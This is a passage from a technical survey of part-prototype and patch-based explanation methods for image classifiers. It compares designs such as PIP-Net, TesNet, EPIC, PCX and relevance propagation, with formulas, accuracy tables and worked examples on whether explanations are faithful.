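It does so with pairs of altered copies of each photograph, for instance with different colours or a different crop. As Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, set out, the alignment loss compares the shares $\hat z'_i$ and $\hat z''_i$ of the same patch in the two copies:

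$$L_A = -\sum_i \log\big(\hat z'_i \cdot \hat z''_i\big)$$

A made-up case with only three prototypes shows what this rewards:

| Shares in one copy | Shares in the other copy | Product | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 0.33 | 1.10 |
| (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) | (0.05, 0.90, 0.05) | 0.09 | 2.38 |
| (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) | (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) | 0.82 | 0.20 |

The loss is low only when both copies assign the patch mostly to the same prototype. The two even splits agree perfectly, but their loss is still 1.10.

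The network could bring this loss to zero by assigning every patch of every photograph to one prototype. A uniformity loss prevents that:

$$L_U = -\sum_j \log \tanh\Big(\sum_{x \,\in\, \text{batch}} a_j(x)\Big)$$

A batch is the set of photographs that the network processes in one training step. The penalty for a prototype is 4.6 if its activations over the batch add up to 0.01, 0.27 if they add up to 1, and almost zero if they add up to 3. One or two clear appearances per batch are enough to keep the penalty low, so rare features can have prototypes too.

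PIP-Net first learns its prototypes from these two losses alone, without class labels. A second stage adds the classification loss, which uses the labels, and trains the whole network. In this stage, $\log(1 + o_c^2)$ replaces the class score $o_c$. The slope of this function falls once the score exceeds 1, so when the right class already scores well, cutting the weights of wrong classes reduces the loss more than raising those of the right class, and many weights fall to zero. In the common evaluation, 858 of 2,048 prototypes remained in use on CUB and 99.3% of the weights were zero, or about 14 prototypes per species.

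The weights also allow PIP-Net to abstain. A ProtoPNet gives even poor matches some points, so some class always comes out ahead. In PIP-Net, a photograph that contains none of the prototypes with a positive weight scores near zero for every class, which a user can read as "none of these". An unfamiliar picture won't always score this low, because each patch's shares must still be divided among the prototypes. The scores stay low only if the shares go to prototypes that no class uses or are spread thinly over many.

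PIP-Net also drops ProtoPNet's projection step, so no single training patch defines a prototype. Instead, the user sees the training patches that score highest for that prototype, chosen after training. This means prototypes don't have to move after training, but the patches are only examples of what a prototype responds to. *Personalized Interpretability* reports that users often encounter prototypes without a clear concept in PIP-Net's explanations.

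The alignment loss makes the prototypes steadier. Of the three networks in the common evaluation, PIP-Net's prototypes changed least in strength and position when the researchers altered brightness, colour and sharpness, although its training includes the same kind of alteration. But a steady prototype can still represent an artefact instead of part of a bird. A signature on a photo remains recognisable after a change of colour, so PIP-Net could well learn a prototype for it before seeing any labels, then connect that prototype to the species whose photos carry it. A sparse, positive weight would at least make such a connection easy to find. Researchers have applied PIP-Net to medical images, where artefacts are common.

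### Angles instead of distances

TesNet (2021) keeps ProtoPNet's ten prototypes per species. To compare directions, it scales every prototype $p$ to length 1 and uses the product $z \cdot p$ as its similarity to a patch embedding $z$. In *Beyond L2*, Soria, Grastien and colleagues (2026) point out the drawback that doubling the length of a patch embedding doubles its similarity to every prototype, even though its direction is the same. They scale the patch embeddings to length 1 as well, which turns the product into the cosine. They also cite a finding from ProtoPNeXt, a framework for training prototype networks, that switching from Euclidean to cosine similarity is the main reason recent networks are so accurate.

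TesNet also pushes the prototypes of a class towards right angles with one another, so that they don't duplicate each other. Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning*, measured how well this works. They drew a box around the best match of each of a class's prototypes and calculated how much the boxes overlapped. A score of 100% means no overlap. With five prototypes per species and a DINOv2 backbone (the predecessor of DINOv3), the results were:

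| Network | Distinctness of patches | Accuracy on CUB |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 12.0% | 88.2% |
| TesNet | 81.9% | 90.4% |
| ProtoPool | 89.6% | 89.9% |
| Zhu and colleagues | 94.5% | 90.8% |

ProtoPNet's five prototypes nearly always matched the same spot, and in the examples shown that spot was often outside the bird. Chen and colleagues designed ProtoPNet for convolutional backbones, so this result is probably unusually bad. Still, the network classified 88% of the photographs correctly while showing users essentially the same patch five times. Making prototypes perpendicular doesn't guarantee that they match different spots either. TesNet scored only 41% with three prototypes per species, and a patch embedding halfway between two perpendicular prototypes has a cosine of 0.71 with both.

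### Groups and averages of patches

ProtoViT (2024) uses a vision transformer, whose patches are often too small to show a whole part, so each prototype is a group of up to four patch embeddings. A greedy search finds the patches in the new photograph that best match the group, and the network adds up their cosine similarities, giving a score between −4 and 4 for a group of four. A user sees a head or a wing as several small squares, which can follow its outline better than a single rectangle. As in ProtoPNet, projection replaces each prototype with real training patches.

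Zhu and colleagues don't learn prototypes by gradient descent at all. Their prototypes are non-parametric, meaning that each one is simply the average of a set of patch embeddings. The method works as follows:

- A frozen DINO backbone computes the patch embeddings, and a separate module discards the background.
- For each species, a clustering algorithm assigns every remaining patch to one of three or five prototypes, with about the same number of patches for each.
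- Each prototype moves towards the average of its patches.
- The prototypes then stay fixed while new layers in the backbone learn to separate the species. An added loss keeps each patch close to its own prototype and away from the species' others.

The equal split forces the prototypes to cover different parts of the bird, so a user sees a head, a wing, a tail and legs. Accuracy fell from 91.0% to 9.3% without the rules on assignment, and to 64.3% without the background filter. The filter should also keep a signature in the corner from becoming a prototype, which none of the designs above can guarantee. But a transformer's patch embeddings can carry information from elsewhere in the image, and the new layers train on labels, so the network might still use the signature through the embedding of a patch that shows a wing.

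In *ProtoSSL*, Song, Sethi and colleagues (2026) object that such averages are not real training examples. Zhu and colleagues show the training patch nearest to each average, but the classifier still uses the average itself. The patch only approximates that average, and a user can't see how closely.

### Learning parts before classes

ProtoSSL, by Song and colleagues, takes PIP-Net's label-free start further. It learns a bank of prototypes from recurring patterns in unlabelled data, and only later uses labels to assign some of them to the classes of a given task. It then projects each assigned prototype onto a real example from its class. On heart recordings (electrocardiograms), ProtoSSL outperformed prototype networks trained with labels when only 256 labelled examples were available. Song and colleagues tested it on heart recordings and audio, so it is unclear whether it would produce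 good image patches.

*DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) does use photographs. It adds a layer of part concepts to a frozen DINOv2 backbone, again without labels. The method selects at most 16 concepts for each image from a bank of 1,024 and assigns every location to exactly one of them. A concept such as "wheel" covers many kinds of wheel, so DisParQ also computes how the region differs from the concept's reference vector and rounds that difference to an entry in a learned codebook. The rounded difference is called an attribute. A small transformer must then reproduce the backbone's summary of the whole image using only the concepts, their locations and their attributes.

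A simple linear classifier scored 89.4% on CUB using the reproduced summary, against 90.4% using the original. PIP-Net scored 88.9% on the same backbone when given class labels. DisParQ's concepts were also purer, with 54.5% of a concept's patches showing the same annotated body part, against 47.0% for PIP-Net. People rated DisParQ's concepts as more consistent too. Without the attributes, accuracy dropped by 12.2 points. Much of what separates the classes is therefore how their parts vary, not which parts are present, and a user who sees only "wing" and "beak" for a species misses this.

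DisParQ's transformer mixes the concepts before classification, so the class scores are not a weighted sum of patch similarities. To explain a prediction, Pardyl and colleagues remove one concept at a time and measure how far the class score falls. This is direct evidence that the classifier relies on a concept, but only for a classifier that takes DisParQ's summary as input, not for one that uses DINOv2 directly. They also warn that visually coherent concepts may still encode spurious correlations.

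### Accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Three recent comparisons include several of these networks. All figures are percentages of CUB test photographs classified correctly:

| Network | *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* | Soria and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 70.2 | 83.9 | 88.2 |
| ProtoPool | 67.3 | 82.5 | 89.9 |
| PIP-Net | 74.0 | 82.7 | – |
| TesNet | – | 86.8 | 90.4 |
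| ProtoPNet with Gaussian prototypes | – | 81.4 | – |
| Non-parametric prototypes | – | – | 90.8 |

(A Gaussian prototype has a spread as well as a centre, so some prototypes tolerate more variation than others.)

ProtoPNet's accuracy varies by 18 points between the columns, while the networks within a column differ by at most 7 points. The backbone and training evidently matter more than the prototype design. The ranking also changes between columns, with PIP-Net almost 4 points ahead of ProtoPNet in the common evaluation but about 1 point behind it in Soria and colleagues' results.

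The low figures in the common evaluation are better evidence of how the three networks compare under the same conditions than of what each design can achieve. All three used a ResNet-50 backbone and a 7 by 7 grid, although PIP-Net was designed with a 28 by 28 grid. The evaluation's researchers tuned the learning rate and training schedule for each network and dataset, but only within this shared set-up. They expected their training to be worse than the original procedures and wanted to see whether the networks stay interpretable under such conditions.

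TesNet outperforms ProtoPNet and ProtoPool in both comparisons that include it. It has as many prototypes as ProtoPNet, so its advantage doesn't come from having more of them.

### How few prototypes are enough

Results on CUB with the same type of backbone, ResNet-34, give a cleaner view of the trade between the number of prototypes and accuracy. They come from the ProtoPShare and ProtoPool papers:

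| Network | Prototypes | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPool | 202 | 80.3 |
| ProtoPNet, two per species | 400 | 72.6 |
| ProtoPShare | 400 | 74.7 |
| ProtoPNet, pruned | 1,655 | 79.5 |
| TesNet | 2,000 | 82.7 |

Cutting ProtoPNet to two prototypes per species lowers its accuracy by about 7 points. The network then has only two features for recognising each species, and species can't share prototypes. Merging prototypes recovers some of the lost accuracy. ProtoPool, which learns the sharing from the start, is more accurate than ProtoPNet while using an eighth as many prototypes. Its accuracy rises with the size of the pool up to about 200 prototypes and then levels off. Ten slots and 202 prototypes allow far more combinations than there are species, so smaller pools are probably less accurate because they hold fewer different features.

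Better backbones weaken the trade. In Zhu and colleagues' tests with DINOv2, ProtoPNet scored 88.5% with three prototypes per species and 88.2% with five.

Elhadri and colleagues note that fewer prototypes are easier to read but more prototypes let a network learn more meaningful ones, and that nobody knows how to find the best number. If the pool is too small, one prototype may have to stand for both a pale belly and a pale sky. A single patch can't show both, and accuracy doesn't reveal the problem.

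Nor does a small pool mean a short explanation. The common evaluation counted the prototypes that reach at least a tenth of the strongest activation in a photograph. It also compared the number of negative weights, which let a match count against a class, with the number of positive ones. On CUB it found:

| Network | Prototypes in use | Active per photograph | Negative weights per 100 positive |
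|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 2,000 | 1,348 | 25 |
| ProtoPool | 205 | 168 | 54 |
| PIP-Net | 858 | 68 | 0 |

ProtoPool has the smallest pool of prototypes, but most of them are active in every photograph. In this training it had one negative weight for every two positive ones, although Rymarczyk and colleagues present it as a network that reasons only from positive matches. It starts with no negative weights but can gain them when the last layer is refitted, whereas PIP-Net doesn't allow them. PIP-Net has four times as many prototypes as ProtoPool, but a user has less than half as many to consider for any one photograph.

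The results are different when the classes are few and unlike each other. On photographs of ten kinds of animal, ProtoPNet and ProtoPool each used 50 prototypes and scored about 90%, while PIP-Net used 214 and scored 91.4%. ProtoPool had three or four prototypes active per photograph, compared with about 71 for PIP-Net.

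## Finding class patches by embedding similarity in a model already trained

Prototypical part networks learn their patches and their classification rule together. Patch mining, which needs no classifier, searches labelled photographs for patches that recur in one class and rarely appear in the others, so its results describe the dataset. Newer methods adapt patch mining to trained classifiers, and the hard part is connecting the patches to how the classifier uses them.

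### Mining street photographs

Doersch, Singh and colleagues (2012), in *What Makes Paris Look like Paris?*, wanted to find the details that make a city recognisable. They collected about 10,000 Google Street View photographs from each of 12 cities, including Paris. Like Singh, Gupta and Efros, they wanted patches that are both frequent and distinguishing, which rules out pavements as well as the Eiffel Tower, since it appears in hardly any of the photographs. The search had four steps:

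1. Sample patches. They drew 25,000 high-contrast patches at random from the Paris photographs. A fixed formula turned each patch into 2,112 numbers describing its edges and colours, which served as its embedding.
2. Find neighbours. For each patch, they found the 20 most similar patches in all 12 cities.
3. Keep the purest. They kept the patches with the highest share of neighbours from Paris and dropped near-duplicates, which left about 1,000.
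4. Refine. They trained a small detector for each remaining patch, using its best matches in Paris as positive examples and patches from the other cities as negative ones. They then ran the detector on photographs it hadn't seen and retrained it on its five best detections, for three rounds in all.

They ranked the finished detectors by how many of their 50 strongest detections were in Paris, and kept the top few hundred.

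The share in the third step is the patch's purity:

$$\text{purity} = \frac{\text{neighbours from the patch's own class}}{\text{all neighbours}}$$

If 17 of a patch's 20 neighbours come from its own class, its purity is 17/20 = 0.85. ProtoPNet uses the same kind of count to decide which prototypes to prune.

Whether 0.85 is high depends on how common the class is. If the neighbours were random draws from the dataset, the results would be:

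| Share of the dataset in the class | Expected neighbours from the class | Chance of 17 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 12 | 1.7 of 20 | practically zero |
| 1 in 2 | 10 of 20 | 0.13% |
| 74% | 14.7 of 20 | 19% |

A purity of 0.85 is ten times the chance level with 12 cities of equal size, but with two equal classes, about 32 of 25,000 patches would reach it by chance. The last row uses the proportion of females in the gazelle study's training set, where 0.85 would be weak evidence that a patch is typical of females. Purities are therefore comparable only between classes of similar size.

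Choosing patches for high purity also tends to favour those whose neighbours look alike. Doersch and colleagues (2015) explain in a later version of the paper that if a patch's matches are a jumble, they will come more or less at random from all the cities. For nearly all its matches to come from Paris, a patch usually has to match one particular thing found there.

The refinement is necessary because a simple similarity measure weights every part of a patch equally. For example, one patch contained a Parisian street sign and, at its right edge, the vertical line where a façade ended. Few patches in the dataset had both, so many of the neighbours matched only the line. The detector learned to give the sign more weight because the line occurs in every city.

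On new photographs, half of them from Paris, the top 100 Paris detectors had 83% of their strongest detections in Paris. The figure for Prague was 92%. People who had been to Paris could tell whether a mined patch came from Paris or Prague 78.5% of the time, compared with 58.1% for random patches. This is good evidence that the patches distinguish the cities, but they may not show architecture. For American cities, the method found few patches, and some showed car brands or road tunnels.

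Siglidis, Holynski and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Data Mining Tools*, ran a new implementation of the method on a worldwide collection of street photographs. It returned more textures and vegetation than in 2012, which they attribute to the curated photographs of the original study. Comparing every patch with every other also becomes very expensive for large datasets. Their alternative is to fine-tune an image generator on the labelled photographs, add noise to a photograph $x$, and measure how much better the generator predicts the noise when it has the label $c$:

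$$T(x \mid c) = \mathbb{E}\big[L(x, \text{no label}) - L(x, c)\big]$$

$L$ is the generator's error, averaged over many random additions of noise. Patches where the label reduces this error most score highest. Siglidis and colleagues call this score typicality, but it measures what distinguishes a class, since the label doesn't help predict a pavement that looks the same in every country. It also gave high scores to flaws from scanning and image processing.

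### The same recipe with modern embeddings

Boneh Shitrit and colleagues adapted patch mining for their gazelle classifier. Their training set has 1,109 cropped photographs from 14 cameras. DINOv3, with its weights frozen, turns each photograph into 196 patch embeddings. The mining again has four steps:

1. Select patches on the animal. DINOv3 also computes a vector that summarises the whole image, called the class token, and its attention weights show how much it draws on each patch. The method keeps the 30% of patches with the highest weights, about 59 per photograph.
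2. Group patches within each photograph. A clustering algorithm, k-means, assigns each embedding to the nearest of up to 16 centres, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats. The method drops groups of fewer than 4 patches and trims those of more than 12.
3. Group the groups. The method averages each group into a single vector, and a second round of k-means sorts the vectors from all the photographs into 96 clusters.
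4. Start from real examples. Each of the 96 prototypes starts as the real group nearest to its cluster's centre, with all 4 to 12 of its embeddings.

A prototype can therefore follow the curve of a horn, which a single square can't.

The most important difference from the Paris method is that these steps don't use the class labels. They don't measure purity, so they treat a cluster of flanks shared by both sexes the same as a cluster of male horns. Training uses the labels only afterwards, to adjust the prototypes and give each one a non-negative weight for each sex. After this adjustment, the prototypes no longer match the real groups exactly. Once training is over, users see the training photographs that activate each prototype most strongly.

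Doersch and colleagues had rejected k-means because it divides the entire embedding space, so rare distinctive patches end up in clusters dominated by ordinary ones. DINOv3's embeddings and the attention filter probably reduce this problem. But with only 96 clusters, a rare feature such as a broken horn could still be absorbed into a larger cluster.

When the classifier compares a prototype with a photograph, the prototype's embeddings compete for patches, which stops both halves of a pair of horns from matching the same horn. An embedding can also opt out if it has no good match. Its gate is

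$$g = \text{sigmoid}\left(\frac{s_{\max} - \alpha}{0.1}\right)$$

where $s_{\max}$ is its highest cosine similarity to any patch and $\alpha$ is a threshold that starts at 0.2. At that threshold, a best match of 0.5 opens the gate to 0.95 and a best match of 0.1 only to 0.27. A gazelle in profile, with one horn visible, then doesn't force the other horn's embedding onto a bush.

The classifier reached a macro-F1 of 0.878 on photographs from eight other cameras. Macro-F1 is the average of the two sexes' F1 scores, each of which accounts for both missed animals and false alarms. Limiting each prototype to a single embedding lowered the macro-F1 to 0.838. The most influential prototypes showed horns, necks and mid-bodies, which field guides also use to tell the sexes apart.

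Three of the prototypes that Boneh Shitrit and colleagues display show habitat, despite the attention filter. These had the least influence, and removing them and briefly retraining the model gave a score of 0.874. They conclude that the classifier relies on anatomy and not on the surroundings. The result shows that the classifier can do without those three prototypes, but it may still use the surroundings. Retraining allows other prototypes to take over their role, and the embedding of a patch on the neck may carry information about the vegetation behind it.

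The gazelle prototypes explain only the classifier built from them, not other classifiers that use DINOv3. An ordinary linear classifier on the same frozen embeddings scored 0.891, and Boneh Shitrit and colleagues point out that it can use regularities in the background.

### Splitting an existing classifier's score

To explain a classifier that already exists, a method has to bring in the classifier's own weights. Many image classifiers end in a simple way that makes this possible. They average the patch embeddings $z_1, \dots, z_N$ of a photograph and multiply the average by a vector of weights $v$ for each class:

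$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} z_n \cdot v$$

Tan, Zhou and Chen (2024), in *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks*, split $v$ into a few parts that each stand for a visible feature. They first collect the patch embeddings of all the training photographs of one class. They then use non-negative matrix factorisation to approximate each embedding as a sum of a few shared vectors $p_1, \dots, p_k$ with non-negative weights. With three vectors per bird species, the vectors tend to match the head, belly and wing, and with five they tend to match the legs and breast as well.

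So far the vectors only describe what photographs of the class contain. The next step brings in the classifier by finding the multiples $\alpha_i$ of the vectors that add up as closely as possible to $v$. A few vectors can't reproduce $v$ exactly, so there is a remainder, which Tan and colleagues divide among the prototypes as $r_1, \dots, r_k$:

$$v = \sum_{i=1}^{k} (\alpha_i p_i + r_i)$$

The parts now add up to exactly $v$, so the classifier's predictions stay the same. Each class score is a sum of contributions from a head, a belly and a wing.

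The typical parts of a class captured little of what a ResNet-34 used to tell ImageNet's 1,000 classes apart. Without the remainder, the model classified only 16.4% of photographs correctly with three prototypes per class and 28.4% with ten. Adding the remainder restored its original accuracy of 75.1%. The gap was smaller for a vision transformer with three prototypes per class, which scored 50.8% without the remainder and 76.3% with it.

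Users can't see the remainder separately. Tan and colleagues divide it so that each share has a heatmap similar to that of the prototype it joins. This works well for keeping the prototypes recognisable. On CUB, 62.3% of the prototypes from a ResNet-34 consistently highlighted the same body part, compared with 15.1% for ProtoPNet. But a user who sees a highlighted head may attribute a contribution to the head's typical appearance when most of it comes from the remainder.

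*EPIC* (Borycki, Trędowicz et al., 2025) leaves the model's weights intact and instead changes the coordinates of its patch embeddings. Like PIP-Net, it treats each channel (one coordinate of a patch embedding) as a prototype. PIP-Net's training separates features into different channels, but in an ordinary network one feature is usually spread over many channels, and the patches that activate a single channel look unrelated.

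EPIC multiplies every patch embedding by an invertible matrix $U$ and the classifier's weights by its inverse, $U^{-1}$. The two cancel out. A two-channel example, with the rotation

$$U = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & -0.6 \\ 0.6 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

gives these results:

| | Patch embedding | Class weights | Contributions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | (3, 4) | (2, 1) | 6 + 4 | 10 |
| After | (0, 5) | (1, 2) | 0 + 10 | 10 |

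The training adjusts only $U$, to raise the channel's value divided by the length of the whole embedding, at the place where the channel is strongest. Borycki and colleagues also call this ratio purity, but it differs from the purity of neighbours. In the example, the second channel's purity rises from 4/5 = 0.8 to 5/5 = 1.

EPIC uses the class only when it explains a prediction. It multiplies each channel's average activation by the weight for the predicted class and shows the channels with the largest products. For each of these channels, it displays the five training photographs with the highest total activation, which can come from any class.

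EPIC matches the original model's accuracy on ImageNet, such as 80.8% with a ResNet-50. InfoDisent, a related method that trains a new final stage for the classifier, scores 67.8% with the same backbone. But keeping the predictions doesn't show that the explanation is right. In the example, every invertible matrix leaves the score at 10, while the contributions can be 6 and 4, 0 and 10, or many other pairs. EPIC picks the matrix that gives the purest channels, which is a sensible choice for readability, but the classifier provides no reason to prefer that matrix over the others.

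A similar problem affects any method that explains a single class score. Adding the same vector to the weights of every class changes all the scores by the same amount, so the softmax probabilities stay the same, but the contributions to each score change. Comparing the contributions to two classes, such as husky and malamute, avoids this problem.

### Prototypes without training photographs

Hospitals and banks often can't share the data a model was trained on. *ProDG* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces the training photographs with pictures from FLUX.1-schnell, which generates images from text prompts. ProDG uses the same kind of matrix as EPIC, restricted to rotations and reflections, so the model's predictions again stay the same.

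ProDG starts by generating pictures from the class names. It assigns each channel the name whose pictures give that channel the highest purity. It then alternates between adjusting the matrix and adjusting each channel's prompt, in both cases to raise the purity. The prompt is now a set of numbers that no longer has to correspond to words. Two penalties keep the prompts close to the original class names and make the pictures for each channel differ. To explain a prediction, ProDG selects channels as EPIC does and draws boxes around the regions of the generated pictures that activate them.

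In a user study, participants had to decide which of two sets of prototypes matched a photograph. One set started from the names of strongly activated classes and the other from random classes. Participants were right 73% of the time on ImageNet and less often on CUB, where the classes look more alike. Borycki and colleagues compare the 73% with 57% for EPIC and 59% for InfoDisent. This comparison favours ProDG, because the EPIC participants had the harder task of choosing between explanations for the two classes that the model rated highest.

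Participants also ranked the three methods by how well they reflected the model's decision. ProDG had the best average rank at 1.85, followed by InfoDisent at 1.95 and EPIC at 2.20. The differences are small, and the paper's wording is unclear about which are statistically significant. The participants couldn't see how the model had decided, so the ranking measures how plausible the explanations seemed rather than how faithful they were to the model.

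Borycki and colleagues acknowledge that ProDG may fail on features that the generator can't draw, and that specialised fields would need their own generators. The same limitation makes ProDG a doubtful tool for finding artefacts. If a classifier relies on a particular photographer's signature, a generator that starts from the name of a bird species may only produce pictures without that signature. The generator could also add details it associates with a species, such as water behind ducks, whether or not the classifier uses them.

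### Clustering what the classifier used

*Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2023) presents PCX, a method that compares whole predictions instead of patches. For every training photograph of a class, PCX calculates how much each internal feature contributed to the class score. It calculates these contributions, or relevances, by layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the score back through the network and divides it at each layer among the features that produced it.

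Each photograph thus becomes a vector of relevances $\nu$. PCX describes the vectors of class $k$ as a mixture of several bell-shaped clusters:

$$p^k(\nu) = \sum_i \lambda_i^k\, \mathcal{N}(\nu;\ \mu_i^k, \Sigma_i^k)$$

Each cluster has a centre $\mu_i^k$, a spread $\Sigma_i^k$ and a share $\lambda_i^k$ of the class. The centre is the prototype, which represents a typical way of arriving at the class. For example, the class "flamingo" has different prototypes for birds seen from different distances. Users see the training photograph nearest to the centre and image regions that illustrate its most relevant features.

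For a new photograph, PCX subtracts the prototype's relevances from the photograph's. In one flamingo photograph, the classifier had used water more and red colour less than it usually does for flamingos. PCX leaves the classifier and its predictions unchanged. It uses the class in two steps, calculating the relevances for that class's score and clustering each class separately.

Dreyer and colleagues chose relevances because a feature can be active in a photograph without affecting the class score. They tested the choice by switching off the most important features in the nearest prototype, one after another, and measuring the drop in the score. Relevances had a modest advantage in a ResNet-18, where the average drop was 14.2 for prototypes made from relevances and 13.1 for prototypes made from average activations.

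Relevances correctly matched 66.5% of new photographs to one of eight related animal classes, compared with 41.6% for average activations. Some of this advantage is expected, since relevances are already tied to a class's score. PCX also revealed several artefacts in ImageNet.

PCX needs enough photographs per class to estimate the spread of each cluster. More prototypes give a finer description, but they also vary more when the training data change.

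### A patch that is common but unused

A made-up example shows why patches that are typical of a class may have nothing to do with its score. Suppose a backbone describes each patch with two numbers, one for how much it resembles a horse's muzzle and one for how much it resembles a fence. A horse photograph has four patches:

- one muzzle, (4, 0)
- two stretches of fence, (0, 4) each
- one patch of sky, (0, 0)

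Most of the horse photographs in the dataset contain a fence, and few of the other photographs do. Of the 20 nearest neighbours of a fence patch, 19 come from horse photographs, so the patch's purity is 0.95.

Three classifiers use this backbone with different weights for "horse". The table shows how the score changes when sky replaces the fence or the muzzle:

| Weights for muzzle and fence | Original score | Without the fence | Without the muzzle |
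|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 0 and 2.5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 2.5 and 1.25 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The embeddings are the same in all three cases, so the neighbours, purities and clusters are too. Mining would return the fence with a purity of 0.95 for each classifier, including the first, which ignores it. Here the fence is both typical of horse photographs and useful for distinguishing them from the rest, but this doesn't show that the classifier uses it.

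The methods that use the classifier's weights get this example right. Tan and colleagues' method would multiply the fence vector by zero for the first classifier, and EPIC would calculate a contribution of zero if its channels stayed unchanged. PCX would give the fence no relevance.

In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) share Chen and colleagues' objection that the model doesn't directly use concepts extracted after training, and add that researchers can therefore only approximate each concept's importance. Tan and colleagues' method and EPIC partly avoid this problem because the contributions they compute add up exactly to the score. But those contributions are computed only at the last layer, after earlier layers have mixed information from different parts of the photograph.

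Suppose the muzzle's embedding is (4, 0) beside a fence and (3, 0) without one. The first classifier still gives fence patches a weight of zero, so an explanation based on the last layer would credit the muzzle with all 5 points. But removing the fence from the photograph would lower the score to 3.75, so the classifier does use the fence, through its effect on the muzzle patch's embedding.

To settle the question, researchers would have to change the photograph itself and run the whole network again. They could replace the fence with grass in many horse photographs and measure how much the gap between the scores for "horse" and the next-best class changes. As a control, like the black pixels in the husky test, they would also replace an equally large area without horse or fence. If removing the fence has a clearly larger effect than the control, the classifier relies on the fence. If the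 effects are about the same, the fence is probably just typical of the class.

Even then, either a muzzle or a fence might be enough for a classifier to predict "horse". Removing only one would not change the prediction, so the experiment should also remove both and compare the result with removing the muzzle alone. Pasting fences into photographs without horses is another useful check.

Such edits are hard to make cleanly in real photographs. Borycki and colleagues tested EPIC on FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated birds that researchers can re-render without a beak or a wing. EPIC matched the best other method tested on a ResNet-50. This result is better evidence of faithfulness than EPIC's unchanged accuracy, although the birds are much simpler than those in CUB and the images lack the accidental artefacts of real photographs.

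## Locating the image region that a prototype responds to

A prototype and the patch embeddings it matches are lists of numbers, so users never see the match itself. They see rectangles that a separate step draws on a training photograph and on the new photograph. Nauta and Seifert excluded this step when they called the networks' reasoning correct by design.

### Enlarging the grid and drawing a box

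Chen and colleagues draw ProtoPNet's rectangles as follows:

1. Run the photograph through the network and keep the prototype's similarity to each of the 49 cells.
2. Enlarge this 7 by 7 map to 224 by 224 pixels, filling in the values between cells by smooth interpolation.
3. Find the map's 95th percentile, the value that 95% of the pixels fall below.
4. Draw the smallest rectangle that contains every pixel at or above that value.

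The percentile sets a minimum size for the box. Five percent of 50,176 pixels is about 2,500, the area of a square 50 pixels wide. The box is at least this large even if the prototype responds to an eye ten pixels wide, and the method draws it even if nothing in the photograph matches well. The box can also be much larger. If the second cell of the second row and the sixth cell of the sixth row score equally high, the box has to contain both and covers more than half the photograph.

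Enlarging the map also makes it look more detailed than it is, because 49 numbers become 50,176. Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2024), in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, warn that non-experts may mistake the smooth result for an estimate of how much each pixel mattered.

ProtoTree uses a variant of the procedure that keeps only the best-matching cell and sets the others to zero before enlarging the map, so the box can't stretch to cover two distant matches. Like ProtoPNet, it still assumes that a cell describes the pixels at the corresponding position in the image.

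### How much of the photograph one cell depends on

A cell's receptive field is much larger than the 32 by 32 pixels that enlargement assigns to it. For a simple backbone such as VGG-19, we can calculate the field's size by hand. VGG-19 has five blocks of layers with 3 by 3 filters. Each filter takes in one neighbouring cell on either side, so it widens the receptive field by twice the distance between neighbouring cells. At the end of each block, a pooling step merges 2 by 2 cells, which widens the field by that distance once more and then doubles the distance.

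| Block | Filter layers | Distance between cells after the block (pixels) | Width of receptive field (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 52 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 124 |
| 5 | 4 | 32 | 268 |

In the last block, for example, the width grows from 124 to 124 + 4 × 32 + 16 = 268 pixels. This is wider than the photograph, so the central cell depends on every pixel. A corner cell's field extends beyond the edges but still includes about 150 by 150 pixels, or 45% of the photograph. The average over all 49 cells is 70%, as Carmichael and colleagues also report. They found that this was the lowest average of any backbone in the earlier prototype papers, most of which had 100%.

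ProtoPNet's code calculates the receptive field but doesn't use it to draw the box around a match. If the box surrounds a bird's wing, the branch below the wing or a signature in the corner may also have contributed to the match.

Even the position of the box rests on the assumption that each cell in the network's grid corresponds to the same position in the image. Carmichael and colleagues point out that a network could swap the rows and columns of its grid. ProtoPNet's class scores would stay the same, because an activation doesn't depend on where the match occurs, but the boxes would be in the wrong places. Convolutional networks don't do this in practice, and their cells usually depend most on nearby pixels, but it takes experiments to find out how much they depend on distant ones.

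### Tracing a match back to the pixels

Gautam and colleagues developed Prototypical Relevance Propagation (PRP) to replace the enlarged map. PRP divides a prototype's similarity score $s$ among the image's pixels. It adapts layer-wise relevance propagation, which PCX uses to divide a class score among internal features.

It starts by assigning the whole score to the cell with the highest similarity, since ProtoPNet discards the other 48. It then splits the score among the channels of that cell's embedding $z$ according to how closely each one matches the prototype $p$:

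$$\gamma_c = \frac{1}{(z_c - p_c)^2 + \varepsilon}, \qquad R_c = \frac{\gamma_c}{\sum_k \gamma_k + \varepsilon}\; s$$

$R_c$ is channel $c$'s share of the similarity score, and $\varepsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. Suppose an embedding has three channels whose squared differences from the prototype are 0.01, 0.04 and 0.04. The squared distance is 0.09, which gives a similarity score of 2.49. The closest channel receives 1.66 of this score, and the other two receive about 0.42 each.

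PRP then carries these shares back through the backbone, one layer at a time. Each unit divides its share among its inputs in proportion to how much each one raised the unit's value. If three inputs contributed 3, 1 and −2, they receive three quarters, one quarter and nothing. The first layer uses a slightly different rule that accounts for the range of possible pixel values. The resulting map has a separate value for every pixel and can highlight areas that are far apart, which an enlarged map of one cell can't do.

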